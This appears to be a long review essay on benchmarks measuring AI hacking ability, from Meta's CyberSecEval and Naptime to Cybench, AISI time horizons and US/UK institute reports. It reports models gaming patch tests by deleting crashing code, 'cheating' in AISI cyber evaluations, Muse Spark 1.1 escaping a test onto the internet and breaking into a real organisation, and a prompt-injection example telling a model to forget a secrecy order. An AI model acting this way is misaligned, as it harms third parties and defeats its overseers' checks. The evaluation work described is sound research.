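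CodeLlama-70B, one of Meta's coding models, shows why the extra measure was needed. It looked like a safety improvement on the version 1 test alone, because it refused attack requests about as often as other leading models and much more often than earlier CodeLlama models. But it also refused 70 per cent of the harmless requests, while several other models refused fewer than 15 per cent. Refusing more did not make it less able. It was among the best models at the exploitation puzzles described below, and because it was open-weight, users could try to modify it to stop refusing.

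Two more tests treated the model as a possible target. The first tested prompt injection, which means giving a model text that gets it to break its operator's rules. In one example, the operator tells the model a secret word and orders it not to reveal it, and the user then tells the model to forget that order. These attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time on average, although the paper gives conflicting ranges for individual models. The second test had 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes, and the models complied with 35 per cent of them. Another language model judged the code by reading it, and nobody ran it.

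The exploitation puzzles were version 2's only test of hacking ability. A generator wrote most of the small programs at random, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and stored a working solution for each. Some puzzles required text that met a list of conditions, such as being 20 characters long with four vowels. Others involved SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a command sent to a database. In the buffer overflow puzzles, as with the museum's badge printer, an overlong input could overwrite a neighbouring number in memory. A model earned 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for changing it to a value in the required range. A final group covered a wider variety of memory flaws.

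Most models scored zero on the SQL injection and buffer overflow puzzles. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt software exploitation "in their present states".

### Naptime

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, challenged that conclusion. They thought Meta had made the puzzles unrealistically hard. A model received the whole program and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning, running the program or correcting an answer that was nearly right. For the buffer overflow puzzles, the prompt did not even mention that the program had a flaw to exploit.

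Their own system, Naptime, let a model browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program as it ran. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system checked the answer automatically. The table gives their results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tested.

| Puzzles | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
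| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Other memory flaws | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand reported improvements of "up to 20x". That figure comes from comparing the score of 0.05 in Meta's paper, which was for a single attempt, with the 1.00 that Naptime reached with ten or more. When Naptime and Meta's prompt each had 20 attempts, the improvement was fivefold. Extra attempts were not the main cause, since a single Naptime attempt scored far higher than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

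Naptime helped much less with the other memory flaws. The figures in that row exclude an unintended shortcut that Glazunov and Brand found in some puzzles, and they rely on an added tool that detects memory errors more consistently. That tool alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26, more than Naptime then added on a single attempt. Meta's original scoring had probably missed some successes.

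Weaker models struggled to use the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow puzzles after 20 attempts with Naptime, against 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, but reached 0.72 when the prompt told it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, so its lower score partly reflected whether it could infer the task.

Models therefore did badly on Meta's puzzles largely because of how Meta tested them. Meta's view that models would not yet disrupt real hacking held up better. Glazunov and Brand also thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could much affect a security researcher's daily work. Each puzzle is a short program that always contains a flaw, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding where to look. Still, by November Google had used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, to find a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite, as Willison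 (2024) noted in *1st November 2024*.

Meta responded in version 3, published a month after the Naptime post. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged Naptime's improvement and listed getting the best performance out of models as a direction for future work. But they again used simple prompts for the exploitation puzzles, and reported that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 per cent. They also wrote that finding flaws in real software required many steps of reasoning with feedback from analysis tools. They considered this beyond current models, although Naptime had just shown a model working this way on small programs.

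### Version 3: phishing and autonomous attacks

For the phishing test, one language model played the attacker and another played a victim with an invented job, interests and background. The attacker had to win the victim's trust and then persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious file. A language model also judged the results, scoring 250 conversations per attacker. Four people graded a small sample on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Their average scores were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, a French open-weight model. The human and machine scores agreed closely, which supports the grading but does not show that real people would have fallen for the messages.

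In the autonomous trials, a model controlled one computer and tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on another, with up to 100 exchanges per run. The testers gave it a short list of leaked passwords, one of which worked. Wan and colleagues appear to describe 85 runs of a single model, but their appendix divides the runs among four models, with only 23 for Llama 3 405B. The models could map the network and find running services, but all their attempts at exploitation failed, and none completed any task that the testers had classed as high risk. Meta judged the risk of autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low. As it acknowledged, it had not tried more advanced prompting or agent designs, which was a serious limitation given Naptime's results.

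### The study with 62 volunteers

Meta's uplift study came closer than any other part of version 3 to measuring what an attacker would gain. Of 141 employees who volunteered, 62 completed it. The study calls 31 of them "experts", who had experience in offensive security, and 31 "novices", who were technical staff without it. Each person spent one hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then another hour attacking a different machine using both a search engine and Llama 3 405B in a chat window. The model had no safeguards. It could not run commands, so participants copied text back and forth.

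Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. The attack had four phases: finding the machine's running services, identifying a possible way in, gaining access, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using records of the commands they had typed.

| Group | Change in phases completed with the model | Average time saved per comparable phase | p-value |
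|---|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

The novices completed 32 of a possible 124 phases without the model and 39 with it, or about 1.0 and 1.3 phases per person. None of them took full control of a machine in either hour. The p-values come from a test of how quickly and how often people completed phases. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the novices' would still have appeared about a third of the time.

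Wan and colleagues correctly reported no significant uplift, but they acknowledge that results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. The study's best single estimate for novices is the 22 per cent, for which they give no margin of error. The results are therefore compatible with either no benefit to novices or a moderate one.

Even that estimate is hard to interpret, because participants always had the model in the second hour. Meta randomised which machine each person attacked first, so any difference between the machines should have roughly balanced out. But practice from the first hour could have made the model look more useful than it was. Time pressure could have had the opposite effect, and so could waiting for the model to finish its answers, which one participant reported doing for the observers' benefit. A fairer design would have given half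 of each group the model in the first hour. RAND's later trial avoided the problem by giving only half of its participants access to AI.

Twenty-two of the novices and 17 of the experts felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but these impressions had almost no correlation with the time they saved. The study supported the common view in 2024 that language models gave hackers little extra help, though it covered only a chatbot and two easy targets.

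### Version 4: patches and alerts

In April 2025 Meta turned to defence, releasing AutoPatchBench, which tests whether a system can repair flaws (Meta, 2025). It contains 136 bugs that fuzzers found in open-source C and C++ programs, each with the developers' fix.

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw, or it can break the program's normal functions. AutoPatchBench therefore fuzzes the patched program for new crashes, then compares its internal state on many inputs with that of the developers' repaired version. In a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, Llama 4 Maverick's patches were eliminated as follows.

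| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 113 |
| Patches that compiled and stopped the original crash | 73 |
| Patches that survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Patches that also passed the comparison with the developers' fix | 12 |
| Patches that security experts accepted | 5 |

The other models did about as well. Each stopped the crash in around 60 per cent of cases, but only 5 to 11 per cent of their patches passed every automatic check. An AutoPatchBench score is the share of bugs with a patch that passes those checks. It may still be too high, since experts rejected seven of the 12 patches that passed in this sample. No patch that the experts accepted failed the comparison.

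The low scores also reflect the simple program that Meta built around the models. It gave them only the functions listed in the crash report, although the cause was often elsewhere. Some models "cheated" by removing or changing code so that the crash could no longer happen, especially when the program repeatedly prompted them to try again. Meta presented the trial as a baseline, not a ranking of models.

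CyberSOCEval, which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, tests skills used in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. It has 609 questions about records of what malicious software did when run in isolation, and 588 about published reports on attackers and their methods (Deason, Bali and colleagues, *CyberSOCEval*, 2025). All are multiple-choice and can have several correct options, and a model scores zero on a question unless it chooses all of them and no others.

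Models scored 23 to 34 per cent on the malware questions, where random guessing would score about 0.6 per cent, and 43 to 53 per cent on the questions about reports, where it would score about 1.7 per cent. A model may partly understand a record and still answer the question wrongly. The scores don't predict how many real alerts a model would handle correctly, because an analyst also has to decide what to ask and when to act. The questions may favour Meta's models, since Llama models drafted most of them before experts checked and edited them. Meta corrected the malware results in October 2025 after a Microsoft team found a bug in the test's code.

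Models trained to reason at length did not show the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned to reason about security analysis. The team did not test GPT-5 or Claude 4, which came out after the work was finished.

### How Meta tests its models in 2026

Meta still uses part of the series. In April 2026, it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes CyberSecEval's two insecure-code tests but measures hacking ability with other benchmarks.

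The insecure-code results have not improved since 2023. Muse Spark and three leading rivals produced code with a known insecure practice in 38 to 46 per cent of cases when continuing existing code, and in 30 to 35 per cent when working from a description. Meta has changed the languages covered, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the original 30 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst of the four on both tests but was well ahead of Muse Spark at hacking, so a model's score for writing safe code is a poor guide to its hacking ability.

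Meta followed much of Project Zero's advice in its hacking tests. It ran Muse Spark as an agent with a command line and Python, gave it up to 24 hours per task and had it make repeated attempts.

| Test | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 CTF tasks) | 65.4% | 93.0% on 37 of the tasks |
| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | 43.5% | 66.6% |
| Single-skill attack tasks | 19 of 27 solved | Not reported |
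| Multi-stage attacks on networks | 0 of 10 solved | Not reported |

The Claude figures for Cybench and CyberGym come from Anthropic. Meta also ran the same Claude model on CyberGym with its own agent, and the model scored 72.2 per cent, so Muse Spark's lower score was probably not due to a poor agent. On Cybench, Meta allowed 100 guesses at each flag and calculated that allowing only one would have lowered Muse Spark's score by 5.6 percentage points. The security company Irregular supplied the other two sets of tasks and counted a task as solved if any of 20 runs succeeded. In some of the multi-stage attacks, Muse Spark broke in when doing so involved a well-known technique, but it consistently failed to move further through the network.

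The same report has an even clearer example than CodeLlama-70B of the difference between willingness and ability. Without outside safeguards, Muse Spark complied with 68.8 per cent of requests to play a scammer in a conversation. In Meta's public chatbot, which adds filters around the same model, the figure was 0.4 per cent or less. The filters greatly reduced what an ordinary user could get from the model but did not change its abilities.

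Meta released an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 August it disclosed that the model had gained unauthorised access to the internet during a cyber test and broken into a real organisation's systems. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model had been attempting a capture-the-flag task and that the incident was reportedly caused by a misconfiguration. The senator questioned Meta's containment of the test and its decision to run the model with reduced safeguards. Meta did not name the organisation, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the break-in was.

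## Capture-the-flag tests graded by human solving time

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) graded each of its 40 CTF tasks by how long people had needed to solve it. When it came out in August 2024, testers mostly sorted tasks by audience, such as high-school students. Those labels were a poor guide to difficulty, as the gap between AISI's and OpenAI's high-school results suggests. In 2026, Muse Spark scored 65.4 per cent on Cybench.

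### Forty tasks and the fastest team

The researchers, from Stanford University, took their tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. They measured difficulty by first-solve time, the time the first team to solve a task took during the contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Contest organisers also assign points to each task, but they do so before the contest, so the points are only a forecast of difficulty.

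Because capturing a flag is all or nothing, the researchers also broke each task into subtasks for partial credit. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that requires one-time passwords. Its five subtasks are questions, starting with which file holds the account details and ending with what the flag is. In one run, GPT-4o captured the flag but named the wrong file as the source of the flaw, so it scored four out of five.

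Each model had one attempt at each task without the subtasks and one with them.

| Model | Flags captured without subtasks | Flags captured with subtasks | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

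Three other models captured between 5 and 7.5 per cent of the flags without subtasks. Without subtasks, models solved tasks that had taken the first human team up to 11 minutes, but none that had taken longer. At least one model solved 73 per cent of the tasks at or below that time. With subtasks to guide it, GPT-4o solved one task that had taken the first human team 52 minutes.

The cut-off at 11 minutes is good evidence that human solving time predicts which tasks models fail. The evidence for the ranking of the models is much weaker. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five-point lead over GPT-4o was only two tasks. With three attempts, the two models tied at seven tasks. Letting the agent work in an interactive terminal then raised Claude's total to eight and lowered GPT-4o's to four.

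The agent was also limited to 15 actions and saw only its last three steps. Most models were limited to 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. If those limits applied to each step, an attempt used at most 120,000 tokens, while AISI allowed 50 million on its harder tasks in 2026. As with InterCode's easy tasks, a better agent might have solved more.

### From 17.5 per cent to saturation

Cybench was free to download and left models plenty of room to improve, so other testers used it, including US AISI (2024) in its evaluation of OpenAI's o1. In less than two years, models had no room left to improve their scores.

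| Date | Model | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 25% | 40 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 37 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 |

The o3-mini figure comes from *Cybench Leaderboard*, a Princeton University page where the model ranked first of nine agents after a single run. The last four figures come from Anthropic, which averaged 30 attempts per task for Opus 4.6 and left out a few tasks it could not run. Because testers used different agents and budgets, it is unclear how much of the trend in the table came from better models.

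Anthropic called Cybench saturated when it released Opus 4.6 in February, after the model solved each of the 37 tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Two months later, in its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. The corrected scores were 89 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 100 per cent for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview solved every task on all ten attempts, and Anthropic wrote that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

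### Four levels of experience

AISI grades its own CTF tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert, according to the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice has less than a year's experience, and an expert task typically calls for more than ten years. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9 per cent of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and on 50 per cent two years later.

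No model completed any expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at them, according to AISI's evaluation, which averaged five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens per run. For the two easier levels, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which allowed a fair comparison with models going back to 2022. Its published results for the two harder levels at the larger budget start only in August 2025, so some of the apparent rise from zero may reflect the budget.

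Scores also depended on the tools and instructions given to the model. AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving these for one leading model, and its success rate on a development set of tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. It also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as before to reach a 25 per cent success rate.

AISI also places its tasks on a single scale of human solving time, because levels of experience are a coarse measure. For example, it is hard to compare a model's rise from 50 to 70 per cent on apprentice tasks with a first success on an expert task.

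### How to compute a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that developed it mainly on software tasks. It has four steps.

1. Estimate how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.
2. Run the model several times on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, plotted against the logarithm of human time. On this scale, going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.
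4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and k that best match the results. For an invented model with h = 60 minutes and k = 1, the curve gives these chances:

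| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

This model has a horizon of an hour at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. With k = 2, success would fall off faster and the 80 per cent horizon would be 30 minutes, but the 50 per cent horizon would still be an hour. A horizon quoted without its success rate is therefore hard to interpret.

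A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model may finish an hour-long task in five minutes, or fail at something a person does in two. In AISI's example, which applies only to tasks similar to those in its suite and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

### How fast the horizon has grown

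To measure progress, testers plot the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and to about an hour and a half at the faster one.

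The earlier estimate covers growth since early 2023, while the later one covers growth since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Leaving out any single model changes the later estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Others have applied METR's method to hacking. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, described work from June 2025 that combined five benchmarks, allowed one attempt per task, and found a 50 per cent horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, later ran tests with ten security professionals and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

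| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The recent estimates of doubling time agree fairly well, considering how much the tasks and human solving times differ. They are also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. The estimated time horizons agree much less, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than any claim that models can do "three-hour tasks".

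Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trends. In May 2026 AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. That July it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

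### Doubts about the human times

Cybench's times come from the fastest team in a contest. These teams are often very good and can split the work among several people, so a typical professional working alone might need several times as long. For this reason, Anthropic's other CTF challenges use rough estimates for one person. AISI either times individual experts or estimates how long they would take. The 11 minutes that models matched in 2024 therefore can't be compared directly with AISI's time horizons.

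This affects the horizons more than their trends. If elite teams were always five times faster than ordinary experts, using ordinary experts' times instead would multiply every horizon by five and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change only if the elite teams' advantage grew or shrank with task difficulty. That is quite possible, but nobody has published the Cybench measurements needed to settle it.

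AISI's experts worked through only a few of the longest tasks, so the times at the top of its scale depend heavily on estimates. Other experts might also have been faster or slower than the ones AISI timed.

### Token limits and missing long tasks

AISI calculated its February trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reported that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when they had between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many such runs.

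A low token limit also affects strong models' results most, because it cuts off the longest tasks first and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80 per cent horizon from roughly two hours to 14. It also made the growth trend over the previous year about 60 per cent steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

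AISI kept the lower limit to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and because without it the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The calculation requires enough failures to show where the success rate falls.

By May 2026 there were hardly any failures left to fit the curve to. Only six of AISI's tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The later figure of 14 hours is longer than any of these tasks, so unless AISI had added longer ones, it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Its error bars are also unusually wide, so I would read it as "many hours".

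 AISI published those error bars in May, for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at the lower limit.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argues that saturation also distorted early comparisons of the same two models. They looked about equal on many of the first benchmarks used, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version. AISI has since put more effort into simulated networks, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had beaten the hardest of those by December 2026.

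### Leaked answers and live contests

Solutions to contest tasks usually end up online, so leaked answers are a concern here too. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from another benchmark, built from a university contest. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended. Memorised solutions are an obvious possible explanation, though the 2023 tasks may simply have been harder.

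Contamination of training data was a small problem when Cybench launched. Nearly all the successful runs were on tasks newer than the model's training data, except for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose data ran to April 2024. That defence no longer applies, because the tasks had been public for about two years or more when Mythos Preview solved them all. The best evidence that contamination does not explain the gains is that scores also rose steeply on AISI's private tasks. However, private tasks do not prevent every shortcut, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

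A live contest avoids leaked answers because the tasks are new to everyone, and it also supplies human opponents. In November 2025, in a contest called NeuroGrid, the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams working with AI. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams did better on most other measures. Overall, they solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, though only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent, and the best AI teams worked three to four times faster.

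The smaller gap at the top suggests that AI helped weaker teams more, but people who choose to enter an AI contest may differ from those who don't. Hack The Box's larger 2026 contest has the same problem. Seventeen of the top 25 teams used agents, compared with 33 of the top 100, which could mean that agents help teams win or that strong teams adopt new tools first. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the organisers had also changed the challenges.

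An AI entrant did less well at Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, in July 2026. It finished 18th in the general division of the final, according to a Korean news report by 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. The report also relayed the view that AI still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. One placing is weak evidence of what the best models of the time could do, because it depends on which model the entrant used, how its builders set it up and how much computing power it had.

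## Joint testing by the US and UK institutes from 2024

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test it before release. Since late 2023, the British and American governments have asked developers for this permission and received it.

### How the two governments got access

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at an AI safety summit it hosted. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. AI companies were doing most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and outsiders could not verify their results. The government also argued that only a state could test for some national security threats, because those tests draw on secret knowledge.

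Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the summit to "deepen" access to their future models before release. AISI was not a regulator and could not enforce the agreement, so it relied on voluntary information sharing. If a model did alarmingly well on a test, AISI could warn the developer and the government but could not stop the release.

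In AISI's first work on hacking, done before the summit, experts from the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and judged how well language models did each one compared with experts. They concluded that the models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that these were expert judgements, with no measurement of how people did without a model.

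The US set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST, following a 2023 executive order by President Biden. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on working together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop shared testing methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

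That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint report covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the report four weeks later, but they had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. A second report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December.

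The institutes tested the same model over the same period and discussed their methods and findings, but each ran its own hacking tests. The US institute used Cybench, the public set of 40 contest tasks. Every model had ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The British institute used 47 tasks, 15 from a university contest and 32 private. Most were at its two easiest levels, technical non-expert and apprentice. Cybench mainly tests finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while the British tasks also covered network operations and the use of operating systems.

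Both institutes compared each new model with models already on the market. The figures below are pass@10 (at least one success in ten attempts), except in the second row.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| US: Cybench, average single attempt | 26.5% | 25.8% | 34.5% | 29.8% |
| UK: non-expert tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
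| UK: apprentice tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

The institutes' results for the upgraded Sonnet agreed more closely than the table suggests. In the US tests, it solved one task fewer than the best reference model at pass@10. In the British tests, it did slightly better than the best reference model, but its lead on the apprentice tasks, 36 per cent to 29, came from solving five tasks out of 14 instead of four. Neither institute found it clearly better at hacking than models already available.

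The results for o1 were harder to reconcile across the two sets of tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, a task that had taken 42 minutes for the first human team to solve it. On the British tasks, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet, and at the easiest level it did worse. This may be partly because the two sets test different skills. The British institute sorted its tasks under nine skills, which did not include cryptography. The early version of o1 that the institutes received also had faults in how it called tools. They adapted their agents to recover from these errors, but a version without the faults might have scored higher.

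The report gives two figures for o1 on apprentice tasks, 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. The summary is more likely to be right, because the report counts 13 tasks at that level. Six of 13 is 46 per cent, and no whole number of tasks gives 36 per cent. If the summary is right, o1 tied with the upgraded Sonnet.

The scores were also rather unstable. The upgraded Sonnet's apprentice score rose from 36 per cent in the first report to 46 per cent in the second, a bigger difference than the seven points that had separated it from its predecessor. The number of apprentice tasks had fallen from 14 to 13, so solving one more task would account for the whole rise.

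The US runs suggest that Cybench's original limit of 15 actions had lowered models' scores. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5 per cent under that limit but averaged 25.3 per cent in the US institute's agent, which allowed 100 messages. Halving the limit to 50 messages would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point.

The British institute also tested how much human help the upgraded Sonnet needed on tasks it had failed alone, by giving it hints or correcting its output as it worked. In one task, the model consistently found two of three vulnerabilities, but even with hints it could not complete the central step, exploiting a flaw in the cryptography. In another, the testers supplied the right strategy and part of the code, but the model still could not write a working exploit. In a third, it found every device on a network and made a correct plan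 but could not carry it out. The report describes only three such tasks, but they are useful evidence about uplift because even a person who knew the answer could not get the model to finish.

Both reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The results are also limited because each new model was compared only with recent ones. This is useful for deciding on one release, because it shows what that release adds. But a series of small changes, each within the margin of error, can add up to a large one that no single report would show.

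### New names and Chinese models

In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials. Its director, Beaumont (2025), described a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* and reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Hacking had been one of its priorities from the start, so the new name affected this work less than its work on some other subjects.

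The US institute changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The 2024 joint reports, by contrast, had stated that their scores could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities" between systems.

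CAISI went on to test other Chinese models, all of them open-weight.

| Chinese model | Hacking test | Score | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5: 73.5%; Claude Opus 4: 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench (known vulnerabilities) | 50.5% | GPT-5: 65.6%; Claude Opus 4: 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 285 hard CTF tasks | 32%, estimated from a sample | GPT-5.5: 71%; Claude Opus 4.6: 46% |
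| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The same CTF tasks | 39.3% | GPT-5.5: 70.5%; Claude Mythos Preview: 65.6% |

The political purpose is a reason to check the method, which holds up fairly well. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind across all subjects. In the same report, CAISI found the Chinese model cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, a result that an agency trying to please Lutnick would be unlikely to invent. The British institute, which has no such mandate, also found open-weight models some months behind in hacking.

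To estimate such gaps, CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method from school examinations, called item response theory. Each model has an ability A and each task a difficulty D, both in points. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

A statistical fit finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best match all the successes and failures. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Across all subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 per cent chance of success.

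The method allows comparisons between models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough. But it gives each model a single ability score, so it can mislead when a model is good at one kind of hacking and poor at another.

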